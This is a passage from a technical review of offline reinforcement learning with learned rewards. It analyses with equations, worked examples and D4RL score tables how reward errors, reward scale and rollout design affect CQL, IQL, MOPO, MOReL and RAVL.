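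The same experiments suggest that a good policy doesn't need Q-values that rank actions well. The rank correlation between the learned Q-values and those of a near-optimal online agent was between −0.04 and 0.11 for CQL, depending on the dataset, and between 0.02 and 0.15 for IQL. Some of the best-scoring policies had correlations near zero. If the ranking is this poor with the true reward, a somewhat less accurate reward may not make the policy much worse. But the test used noisy variations on the trained policies' actions, and such small differences are hard for any Q-function to rank.

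Policies trained in practice also stay only roughly "near the data". Kostrikov and colleagues use a Gaussian policy whose mean is a weighted average of the recorded actions. If the data for some state contains only the actions −1 and +1, with equal weights, the mean is 0, an action that isn't in the data. Staying near recorded actions doesn't guarantee familiar states either. Kumar and colleagues point out that CQL never evaluates unfamiliar states during training, but that the finished policy may still reach them.

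### Training with a reward of zero

A reward of zero everywhere contains no information about the task, so whatever policy comes out reflects the data and the algorithm.

The simplest case is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the older method from which IQL takes its last step. AWR fits the state value to the recorded returns and weights each action by the exponential of its return minus that value. Shin and colleagues work through the case where every reward is zero. The returns and the fitted value are then also zero, so every action gets the weight $e^0 = 1$ and the loss is exactly that of behavioural cloning.

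The same holds for IQL, even though it computes values from other values. With $r = 0$, the Q-target is $\gamma V(s')$. Suppose training has converged, and let $M$ be the largest absolute value of $V$ over the recorded states. Then no Q-value exceeds $\gamma M in absolute value. An expectile lies between the lowest and highest of the values it summarises, so $V$ can't exceed $\gamma M$ in absolute value either. Hence $M \le \gamma M$, which is possible only if $M = 0$. All advantages are therefore zero, all weights are 1, and IQL becomes behavioural cloning for any $\tau$ and $\beta$. Before convergence, the random initial values still affect the weights, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ their contribution shrinks to less than 1% of its initial size after 500 full rounds of updates.

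A constant reward $c$ gives the same result if episodes never end, because every value is then $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the advantages are again zero. Shin and colleagues note that if some recorded episodes end early, AWR favours the actions that lead to longer episodes when $c$ is positive and to shorter ones when it is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues, following advice from the dataset's makers, subtract 1 from every AntMaze reward. Someone who replaces the rewards with zeros but keeps that step accidentally trains on −1 everywhere, which favours short routes to the goal if the recorded episodes end there.

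For CQL, the result comes from a theorem of Kumar and colleagues about a slightly simpler version of the algorithm, in a finite problem without a neural network. They show that it finds the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\right]$$

where both the return $J$ and the visits $d^\pi$ refer to the decision process that the recorded transitions define. The sum in the brackets is the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. When the reward is zero, so is $J$ for every policy, and the maximum is the behaviour policy itself.

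The version of CQL used in practice, with the logarithm of a sum, gives a similar result. A policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$ gives an action the log-probability $Q(s,a) - \log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$, which is the bracket in CQL's loss with the sign reversed. Minimising the regulariser is therefore the same as training this policy to clone the recorded actions. The Bellman error also pulls all Q-values towards zero, so the cloning is incomplete, but recorded actions keep higher values than unrecorded ones even though no action has received any reward.

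All three methods tend to imitate the data when the reward is uninformative. Li and colleagues describe the broader effect as an incentive to stay within the data support. Whether imitation is good enough depends on the policy that collected the data.

### How far an error moves the policy

Suppose a state has two recorded actions, and the better one's true advantage is 1.0 higher. With $\beta = 3$, IQL weights the better action $e^{3} \approx 20$ times as heavily. If reward errors shrink the gap by 30%, to 0.7, the ratio falls to $e^{2.1} \approx 8$. If both actions are equally common in the data, the policy still takes the better one 89% of the time, down from 95%. IQL gives the worse action more weight only if the errors shrink the gap by more than 1.0, which makes it negative. At a learned gap of −0.3, the policy takes the better action 29% of the time.

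A rare good action has less margin for error, however, because the final policy multiplies the weights by how often each action occurs in the data. If the better action makes up only 10% of the recorded choices, the policy picks it 69% of the time with the true gap but 48% with a gap of 0.7, so it becomes the less likely choice even though the gap keeps its sign. A Gaussian policy is also sensitive to the weights themselves. If the better action is +1 and the worse −1, and both are recorded equally often, the policy's mean moves from 0.90 to 0.78 when the gap falls to 0.7. That shift would hardly matter on some robots but might make others fall.

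To compare CQL, take a problem with a single state and two actions of equal true value, where the reward model overrates one action by 1. Let $p$ be the share of that action in the data and $q$ its share in the policy. The divergence is then $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, and maximising CQL's objective gives

$$q = p + \frac{p(1-p)}{2\alpha}$$

as long as the result is below 1. For IQL, the share follows from the weights as before.

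| Share of the overrated action in the data | Share in CQL's policy, α = 1 | Share in IQL's policy, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rows show that, in idealised form, neither method chooses an action that is missing from the data, however much the reward model overrates it, and that a rare action stays much less likely than a common one with the same error. A neural network can make the distinction between missing and present actions less sharp. The columns don't show that CQL is more robust, because $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ aren't equivalent settings, and CQL would respond just as weakly to a real difference between the actions as to an error.

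This protection also limits how far a correct reward can improve the policy. Fu, Wu and Boulet found that IQL improved when they loosened the requirement that its policy step use only recorded actions. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists an alternative last step for IQL, which directly trains the policy to choose actions with higher Q-values and adds a cloning term. This step uses Q-values for unrecorded actions, so it gives up part of IQL's protection against errors in those values.

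### Good and bad actions that are both well covered

CQL and IQL depend on the reward to avoid bad actions that are common in the data. If half of the recorded actions in a state are good and half are bad, only the reward distinguishes them, so a reward error that reverses their order makes the policy prefer the bad ones.

With an uninformative reward, CQL and IQL would each score roughly the same as behavioural cloning, so the gap between the cloning score and the score with the true reward indicates how much of a method's performance depends on the reward. The following scores come from the original CQL and IQL papers, each with its own cloning baseline. The random-expert data mixes recordings of an expert and a random policy.

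| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | Method with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah expert | 107.0 | 104.8 (CQL) |
| HalfCheetah random-expert | 1.3 | 92.5 (CQL) |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.5 | 109.6 (IQL) |
| AntMaze medium play | 0.0 | 71.2 (IQL) |

The reward adds nothing on the expert data, but nearly the whole score depends on it on the random-expert data, where CQL has to learn which of the two kinds of behaviour to follow. Even the true reward doesn't fully solve this problem. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's scores on such mixtures fall as the random share grows. This is consistent with CQL's regulariser pulling the policy towards the average of the data.

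Shin and colleagues say that a good policy needs a learned reward in two settings, when the data is highly varied and when it comes from several tasks. In both, the dataset includes many behaviours that are wrong for the task. A policy trained on a misleading reward can also score lower than one trained by behaviour cloning, since the reward may favour the bad behaviour over the mixture of behaviours in the data.

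### Errors that add up over many steps

The gap of 1.0 in the IQL example is between Q-values, which accumulate reward errors just as returns do. If the learned reward is 0.05 too high at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the Q-value is up to 5 too high.

An error shared by all actions cancels in the advantage, but an error does harm when one action leads to a region that the reward model overrates and another doesn't. Suppose the first action is truly worse by 1.0, and the reward at every step after it is 0.05 too high. After 23 such steps, the accumulated error exceeds 1.0 and the preference reverses. D4RL's walking and hopping episodes can last a thousand steps, so a bias that looks negligible next to the individual rewards can determine which behaviour the policy copies. This can happen entirely on recorded transitions, where neither CQL nor IQL protects against it.

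Reward errors that average to zero over the data can also bias the learned values. Suppose all true rewards are 0, but every state has two equally common recorded actions with learned rewards of +0.2 and −0.2. IQL's upper expectile gives more weight to the overrated action, and each round of updates passes the surplus back to the previous state. The state value ends up at 8 with $\tau = 0.7$ and at 16 with $\tau = 0.9$, instead of the true value of 0. A state with one recorded action and a correct reward has no such surplus, so IQL will tend to choose routes through states where the learned rewards vary more. A high $\tau$ helps on AntMaze because it gives more weight to the best recorded actions, but it also increases the weight on the most overrated ones.

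Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, CQL's pessimism keeps it from overestimating the value of its own policy. Their proof allows for sampling noise in the recorded rewards, but not for a systematic overestimate. By the formula above, the penalty lowers the estimated value by $\alpha$ times the average divergence, and the reward error raises it by the average overestimate, both divided by $1-\gamma$. The guarantee therefore holds only if $\alpha$ times the divergence is at least as large as the overestimate per step. With $\alpha = 5$ and two equally common actions, a policy that takes one of them 55% of the time has a divergence of 0.01, which offsets an overestimate of 0.05. A policy identical to the behaviour policy has a divergence of zero, so CQL will overestimate its value by the full 5 points.

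### Reward scale

Rescaling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged but alters what CQL and IQL learn. In IQL, doubling all rewards doubles $Q$, $V$ and the advantages, so the weights become $e^{2\beta A}$, just as if $\beta$ had doubled. If a reward model ranks everything correctly but its rewards are ten times too small, the weight ratio of 20 falls to 1.35, and IQL comes close to plain behavior cloning. If its rewards are ten times too large, many good actions reach the cap of 100, and IQL gives them all the same weight. The cap applies from an advantage of about 1.5 with $\beta = 3$, and from about 0.46 with $\beta = 10$.

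Kostrikov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3 for the walking and hopping robots, 10 for AntMaze, and 0.5 for the Adroit and kitchen tasks. For the walking and hopping robots, they also divide all rewards by the difference between the best and worst return in the dataset. With a learned reward, this division cancels any error in scale, because the difference grows by the same factor as the rewards. But if the reward model greatly overrates a single trajectory, the difference becomes large, all other advantages shrink, and the policy moves towards behavior cloning.

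In CQL, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the objective as dividing $\alpha$ by ten. If the reward is too small, the learned policy stays at the behaviour policy, and if it is too large, the pessimism weakens. Rescaling the reward doesn't reliably fix this, since *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that normalising it made CQL worse.

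Kumar and colleagues tried a fixed $\alpha$ of 5 and an automatic version, and the automatic version performed better on D4RL. It raises $\alpha$ while the bracket in the loss is above a chosen threshold and lowers $\alpha$ towards zero while the bracket is below the threshold. In preliminary runs, a threshold of 2 sometimes drove $\alpha$ into the millions and the Q-values down to about −1,000,000. On human demonstrations, a threshold of 10 let some Q-values rise above 1,000,000. The threshold has the same units as the Q-values, so it has to fit the scale of the reward, just as a fixed $\alpha$ does.

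The automatic version may also stop imitating when the reward is zero. If all Q-values are equal, the bracket is the logarithm of the volume of the action space. HalfCheetah has six action dimensions, each from −1 to 1, so the volume is 64 and the logarithm is 4.2. This is below the threshold of 10 that Kumar and colleagues used for the walking and hopping robots, so $\alpha$ would fall towards zero and CQL would lose its preference for recorded actions until errors in the Q-values raised the bracket again.

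In tasks without early endings, a constant added to the learned reward changes neither IQL's advantages nor CQL's bracket.

No one can know in advance which $\alpha$ or $\beta$ fits the scale of a learned reward. Tuning in the simulator, which Jackson and colleagues warn about, relies on the true return. Without a simulator, the obvious substitute is to choose the setting with the highest estimated return under the learned reward. For IQL, this will tend to favour a large $\beta$, because a policy that follows the learned reward more closely scores better on it, even if that reward is wrong.

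## How model-generated rollouts use the reward

A model-based method calls the reward model throughout training, once for every transition it generates. Many offline methods, including MOPO and COMBO, do this with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced for online learning.

### The MBPO procedure

With a fixed dataset, MBPO works like this:

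1. Fit several neural networks to the recorded transitions. Each takes a state and an action, and outputs a normal distribution over the next state and the reward.
2. Draw a starting state from the dataset.
3. Let the current policy choose an action, pick one of the networks at random, and sample the next state and the reward from its prediction.
4. Repeat step 3 from the predicted state until the rollout has $k$ transitions, and store them in a separate buffer.
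5. Update the Q-function and the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) on batches of recorded and generated transitions, then go back to step 2 with the new policy.

Earlier methods started rollouts at the beginning of the task, so each rollout had to be as long as the task, and prediction errors built up. MBPO instead generates many short rollouts starting from recorded states across the dataset.

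In the online version, the policy also collects new real data, and the networks train again on it. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* suggests that some model error may help in this setting, because an optimistic policy can collect better data. Offline, the networks train only once, so their errors remain.

For MOPO, Yu and colleagues trained seven networks and kept the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Their rollouts had five steps on eight of the twelve D4RL datasets and one step on the other four. They picked these lengths by the final score in the simulator, so the choice relied on the true reward. They also built two tasks that the recorded behaviour doesn't solve. They used five-step rollouts for the task where the HalfCheetah robot has to jump while running, and 25-step rollouts for the one where a four-legged robot has to run at a 30-degree angle.

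Only 5% of the 256 transitions in each training batch came from the dataset, which makes about 13 recorded transitions and 243 generated ones. This ratio of 19 generated transitions to 1 recorded is at the upper end of the usual range for MBPO, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives as 5 to 20. Yu and colleagues also tried leaving the recorded transitions out of the batches, using MBPO without MOPO's penalty. Without them, the scores were higher on six of the twelve datasets and within one standard deviation on nine. So even when the dataset contains the true rewards, almost all the rewards that the Q-function learns from are predictions, and the few true ones seem to do little to correct them.

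### Three routes for error

Some errors arise because the reward model has to score unfamiliar states and actions. In a one-step rollout, the state is recorded but the policy's action may be new. From the second step on, the state is also generated, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that generated data may differ more from the recorded data as rollouts get longer. In their jumping and angled-running tasks, Yu and colleagues chose rollout actions at random instead of with the policy because this worked better, so the reward model had to score actions that no sensible controller would take. *CLARE* (2023), a method that learns its reward from demonstrations, calls the error on unfamiliar states and actions reward extrapolation error, and lowers the learned reward on generated transitions that may be far from the data.

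Even if the reward function is perfect, the reward can also be wrong because the predicted state is wrong. In the jumping task, the reward includes 15 times the height the robot gains, so if the dynamics model predicts a height 0.02 too great, the reward is 0.3 too high. Methods that plan with a learned model face both problems. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) lists reward predictions, along with dynamics and value predictions, among the estimates that get worse when a planner scores trajectories unlike those in its data.

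Finally, overestimates and underestimates may roughly cancel on a fixed set of states, but a policy under training visits the overestimated states more often and the underestimated ones less. This is called model exploitation, and errors in either the reward model or the dynamics model can cause it.

### The telescoping lemma with a learned reward

Yu and colleagues base MOPO on an identity for the difference between a policy's return in the learned dynamics $\hat T$ and its return in the true dynamics $T$. To prove it, they consider a policy that runs in the learned dynamics for the first $j$ steps and in the true dynamics after that. With $j = 0$ this gives the true return, and as $j$ grows it approaches the return in the model. Each increase of $j$ by one replaces a single true transition with a generated one, which changes the return by the difference in value between the two next states.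 Let $V^\pi$ be the policy's true value function. Then the average difference at a given state and action is

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]$$

Adding up the changes over all steps gives the telescoping lemma:

$$J_{\hat T, r}(\pi) - J_{T, r}(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}[G(s,a)]$$

Here $\hat d^\pi$ is the policy's visitation distribution in the learned dynamics. Both returns use the true reward $r$. Yu and colleagues say in a footnote that their theory covers only a known reward, and suggest treating an unknown reward as an extra part of the next state.

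A more direct extension is to switch from $r$ to the learned reward $\hat r$ while staying in the learned dynamics. This changes the return by the average of $\hat r - r$ over the generated states and actions, divided by $1-\gamma$. Together with the lemma, this gives

$$J_{\hat T,\hat r}(\pi) - J_{T,r}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}\big[\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a) + \gamma\, G(s,a)\big]$$

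The error in the estimated return is therefore the discounted sum of two terms, the reward error and $\gamma$ times the value error from the dynamics model. These can have opposite signs and cancel. The reward term has the same form as in the earlier identity for a policy in its true environment, but it averages over the states the policy visits in the model, some of which may not exist in reality.

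The formula also shows that a rare dynamics error can do much more damage than an equally rare reward error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100. Suppose that in one of every thousand generated transitions, the robot lands on its feet when it would really have fallen, and the two next states differ in value by 50. The estimated return is then about 5 points too high. If the reward model is instead wrong by 1 equally often, the estimate is off by only 0.1 points. But a reward bias of 0.02 at every step does as much harm as a dynamics model whose predicted next states are always worth about 0.02 more than the real ones.

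This comparison assumes that reward errors are no larger than the rewards themselves, but an ordinary neural network's errors have no such limit. Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained MOPO's networks on 100,000 HalfCheetah transitions from five controllers of varying skill, and trained a policy in the resulting model without an uncertainty penalty. They then generated 60 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The model predicted rewards of more than a million in absolute value in six episodes, and the largest in the other 54 was 12.29. A single reward of a million among a million generated transitions raises the average reward by 1, so even very few such rewards can distort training.

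None of the 60 episodes had a reward beyond 12.29 in its first five steps, and two had one in the first ten. Clark and colleagues stress that they only wanted to show that such rewards can occur early in a rollout, and that the experiment doesn't show how common they are. They also suspect that the dynamics model contributed by leading the policy into unnatural states.

It may be impossible to say how much of an estimate's error comes from the reward model, because the split depends on the order in which the learned reward and dynamics are introduced. One can also derive the total error by first replacing the true reward with the learned one in the true environment, then replacing the dynamics. The reward error is then averaged over the state-action pairs visited in the true environment, and the dynamics term uses values under the learned reward. The total is the same in either order, but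 the sizes of the two parts usually change.

### Selection among overestimated actions

Suppose a method picks the action with the highest learned reward from 50 equally good actions, none of which is in the data. If the reward model's errors on these actions are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the model overestimates the chosen action's reward by about 0.22 on average. If the method instead picks between two equally good actions that are in the data, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the average overestimate is about 0.01. The larger errors account for a factor of five in this twentyfold difference, and the larger number of actions accounts for a factor of four.

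If this happens at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy's estimated return is too high by about 22 points in the first case and about 1 point in the second.

Choosing an overestimated action does no harm if the alternatives are no better. But if one of the 50 actions is truly better than the others by 0.3, and the errors are 0.1, the method picks it only about 76% of the time. If there are two recorded actions with the same gap, and the errors are 0.02, it practically always picks the better one.

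Assuming independent errors probably overstates the effect. A network's errors on similar actions tend to be similar, so 50 neighbouring actions may be equivalent to only a few independent draws. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the average overestimate falls from 0.22 to about 0.07. However, an overestimate shared by a whole region can still attract the policy from elsewhere.

Real datasets also contain more than two actions in similar states, and CQL's policy can choose unrecorded actions with overestimated Q-values. So the twentyfold difference isn't an estimate of how much more reward accuracy model-based methods need. The example does give reasons to expect them to need more, since they apply the reward model where its errors are probably larger and choose from more of its predictions. MOPO's uncertainty penalty is meant to counter this selection.

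### Conditions that keep generated rewards accurate

Short rollouts keep the reward model close to its training data. In the bound that Janner and colleagues prove for branched rollouts, the part due to model error grows in proportion to $k$:

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,k\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\epsilon$ is the distance between the predicted and true transition probabilities under the current policy. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this term is 2 points for one-step rollouts, 10 for five steps and 50 for 25. Another part of the bound shrinks as the rollout length $k$ grows, because longer rollouts reflect the current policy better. Under worst-case assumptions about how the model generalises, the bound is still best when the model is not used at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the model generalised.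 Its error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

In their Hopper experiments, lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. A trained Hopper policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns, whereas a policy exploiting the model's errors would produce overestimates. These experiments were all online, however, so new data kept correcting the model.

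Offline training provides similar evidence. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the rewards that policies received in short model rollouts with the rewards under the true dynamics. The averages were 4.89 in the model and 5.01 under the true dynamics on HalfCheetah medium, 2.37 and 2.44 on Hopper medium-replay, and 3.96 and 3.96 on Walker2d medium-expert. If the policies had been exploiting the reward model, the predicted rewards should have been clearly higher than the true ones, though similar averages don't rule out errors on individual transitions.

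However, short rollouts don't limit how many reward errors add up, because each of the Q-function's targets includes the estimated value of the next state. A constant reward bias accumulates even with one-step rollouts, as it does in CQL and IQL.

Simple reward functions also help. In the jumping task, the reward is the running reward plus a term proportional to height, and a network may extrapolate such a formula reasonably well. The best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 under the new reward, and MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. But simplicity isn't sufficient. In the angled-running task, the reward is just as simple at 90 degrees as at 30, yet MOPO's return at 90 degrees was −503, far below the best recorded return of 839. Yu and colleagues attribute this to states completely outside the data, where the dynamics model must also extrapolate. A reward model trained on preferences may also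 represent a simple task by a complicated function, because preferences only loosely determine the rewards of individual steps.

When the reward function is known, no reward model is needed. In the extended lemma, $\hat r - r$ is then zero everywhere, so only the dynamics term remains. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes learning a reward model only when the reward is unknown.

An algorithm trained mostly on predicted rewards can outperform one trained on the true rewards. Yu and colleagues ran MBPO on the D4RL datasets and compared its scores with those the original D4RL paper reported for plain SAC, although neither algorithm was designed for offline use. SAC trained on the true logged rewards and MBPO mostly on predicted ones, yet MBPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets, for example 49.8 against 1.9 on Hopper medium-replay. A likely reason is that MBPO's model learns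 rewards and next states by ordinary regression on recorded targets, whereas SAC's targets include its own unreliable Q-values for unrecorded actions. But SAC has no pessimism, so this comparison doesn't show how MBPO would compare with CQL if both trained on the same learned reward.

### Failure with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues tested whether an error-free model produces the best policies, as it should if reward and dynamics errors were the only problem. They replaced the learned model with the true environment, including its rewards, and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. They used MOBILE, a strong model-based method with an uncertainty penalty. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty becomes zero, and MOPO and the other penalty-based methods they consider become the same algorithm.

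| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

On most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the score collapses with the perfect model. Sims and colleagues trace this to the ends of the short rollouts. If rollouts have five steps, for example, some states can be reached from a recorded state in five steps but not in fewer, whatever the policy. Such a state, which they call edge-of-reach, appears in the buffer only as a next state $s'$ and never as a state $s$ from which the policy acts. The Q-function's value there is used in the training targets for the preceding step, but no update corrects it. If the value is too high,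 the policy moves towards that state and the overestimate spreads to the states before it.

An error in the value estimate at the end of a rollout can be much larger than a plausible reward error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value that is 50 too high at the end of a five-step rollout makes the estimate at the start up to 47.5 too high. A reward that is 0.2 too high at each of the five steps adds about 1.

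Sims and colleagues tested the explanation on a small task in which a point moves around a plane. They used the true dynamics but cut the rollouts from the full episode length of 30 steps to 10. The Q-values grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they inserted the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, the policy learned the task, even though this changed the values of only 0.4% of states over training.

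The size of the Q-values also helps to identify the cause on D4RL. When Sims and colleagues trained on a learned model without a penalty, the Q-values rose above ten billion. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Q-values that large would require rewards of around a hundred million per step, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10. The true Q-values therefore could not exceed 1,000, and no reward error in the generated data could account for the rest. Clark and colleagues likewise found that their Q-functions could become unstable without extreme reward predictions. Edge-of-reach states would explain this, although Clark and colleagues did not test for them.

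The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose is reach-aware value learning (RAVL). It trains several Q-functions (ten for most of the D4RL datasets) and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target:

$$y = \hat r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

An extra term in the loss keeps the Q-functions different. They disagree most at states where none of them has been updated, so their minimum is low at these edge-of-reach states. As the table shows, RAVL keeps working with the true model. With a learned model, it roughly matches the best earlier methods without a penalty for model uncertainty.

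However, RAVL offers little protection against a wrong reward. All its Q-functions train on the same $\hat r$, so if the reward model overrates a generated transition, they all learn the overestimate, and taking their minimum doesn't remove it.

Shorter rollouts keep the reward model's inputs closer to its training data, but they leave more edge-of-reach states, which the policy can reach only at the last step. With one-step rollouts, every generated next state is at the end of its rollout, and its value isn't corrected unless it resembles a recorded state. A better reward model may therefore not help a model-based method that scores poorly with a learned reward. Sims and colleagues think edge-of-reach states are the main problem on D4RL because its dynamics are easy to learn, and they expect model errors to matter more on harder tasks.

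## Uncertainty penalties and the reward errors they miss

MOPO, MOReL and COMBO each penalize a policy for relying on generated transitions, which limits how far it can exploit the learned models. They were designed mainly to handle errors in the dynamics model, so any protection they give against reward errors is partly accidental.

### MOPO's penalised reward

MOPO trains its policy in the learned dynamics, on a penalised reward:

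$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the error of the dynamics model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of error. Yu and colleagues derive the penalty from the telescoping lemma, which gives the error in a policy's return in the model as the discounted sum of $\gamma G$, where $G$ is the error in the next state's value. $G$ depends on the unknown true value function, so they replace it with an upper bound. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, no value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $|G|$ is at most that number times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If $u$ is at least as large as this distance everywhere, setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ makes the penalty at least as large as $\gamma|G|$, so the penalised return in the model, $\tilde J(\pi)$, is never higher than the true return $J(\pi)$.

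The guarantee for MOPO's policy $\hat\pi$ follows in three steps. Let $P(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of the penalties that a policy $\pi$ collects in the model. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2P(\pi)$$

The first step is the lower bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return. The third holds because the model may underestimate the return of $\pi$ by up to $P(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $P(\pi)$. If the behaviour policy incurs an average penalty of 0.02 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its total penalty is 2 points, so MOPO's policy is at most 4 points worse than the behaviour policy.

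All this assumes a known reward. With a learned reward $\hat r$, the extended lemma adds the reward error to the dynamics term, and the lower bound is safe if

$$\lambda\,u(s,a) \ge |\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)| + \gamma\,|G(s,a)|$$

Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, in which case $u$ has to bound the errors in both the reward and the dynamics. If $u$ covers only the dynamics, the guaranteed return falls by a further $(\epsilon_\pi + \epsilon_{\hat\pi})/(1-\gamma)$, where each $\epsilon$ is the mean absolute reward error on the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The penalty then does nothing to keep $\epsilon_{\hat\pi}$ small. If both errors are 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is 10 points.

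A dynamics penalty can still offset some reward error if it is larger than the dynamics error requires. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theoretical $\lambda$ is 99, so a distance of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99 per step. If the actual value error there is 0.2, about 0.8 of the penalty is left over, enough to offset most plausible reward errors. But where the dynamics model is accurate, $u$ is close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to offset reward errors. A dynamics penalty therefore tends to protect against reward errors only in unfamiliar regions.

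### What MOPO's uncertainty estimate measures

In the practical version, Yu and colleagues compute the overall size of each network's predicted standard deviations and use the largest as $u$. The same networks predict the next state and the reward, so $u$ also takes in the reward's standard deviation, but this has less effect than one might hope.

One reason is that the reward is only one of the networks' many outputs. HalfCheetah's state has 17 numbers, so with the reward there are 18 outputs. If every output has a standard deviation of 0.1, their combined size (the square root of the sum of squares) is 0.42. Doubling the reward's standard deviation raises this to 0.46, or by 8%.

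The other reason is that the predicted standard deviation describes how widely the training targets scatter around the prediction. If the dataset contains true rewards, a large scatter may at least indicate where the reward is hard to predict. If a preference-trained reward model supplied the labels, the networks' uncertainty reflects only how well they reproduce those labels. For example, if the reward model consistently overrates fast running, every network learns the inflated reward with a small standard deviation, so the penalty is near zero and the overestimate remains. Measuring disagreement between the networks wouldn't help either, since they all predict the same inflated reward.

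The estimate may not even work well for the errors it was designed to detect. In the *COMBO* paper, Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the true model error from MOPO's estimate on the jumping and angled-running tasks, and found that it predicted poorly. They had acknowledged in the MOPO paper that the estimate has no theoretical guarantee, which is also why they let the user choose $\lambda$.

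### MOReL's terminal state

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is guaranteed to be at most a threshold $\alpha$. In the model, every unknown pair leads to HALT, an extra state that the policy can never leave and where each step has a reward of $-\kappa$. Kidambi and colleagues set $\kappa$ to the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$ in their analysis. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, HALT has a value of −100, the lowest any state can have.

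This makes MOReL robust to most reward errors in unknown regions. In the formal definition, the policy collects the unknown pair's reward once and then receives the HALT penalty at every later step, so the pair is worth its reward minus 99. Even overestimating that reward by 50 wouldn't make the pair look better than a known action worth 0. That would take a predicted reward above 99, such as the million-point rewards that Clark and colleagues found in MOPO's model.

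Known pairs have no such protection, because "known" refers only to the dynamics. The theorem bounds how far the pessimistic model can overvalue a policy, and its main term is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, this is 19.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The theorem has no term for reward error because Kidambi and colleagues assume a known reward. If the reward is learned and can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ on known pairs, the bound needs another term, $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 points for an error of 0.2.

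The practical version of the detector also leaves out the reward. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOReL labels a state-action pair unknown if any two models in the ensemble predict next states that are too far apart. Li and colleagues analyse a variant that also learns the reward and defines known pairs differently. They prove that it can tolerate a wrong reward if policies that stay within the data support do well whatever reward they are trained on.

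The reward in the terminal state matters too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in an absorbing state, but with a reward of 0. This is pessimistic only if continuing is worth more than 0. Preferences between segments of equal length don't determine the constant offset in the reward, so a reward model trained on them may well give ordinary good behaviour −0.1 per step. Continuing is then worth −10 and leaving the known region is worth 0, so training favours leaving. MOReL avoids this as long as $-\kappa$ is at or below the lowest learned reward.

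### COMBO's value penalty

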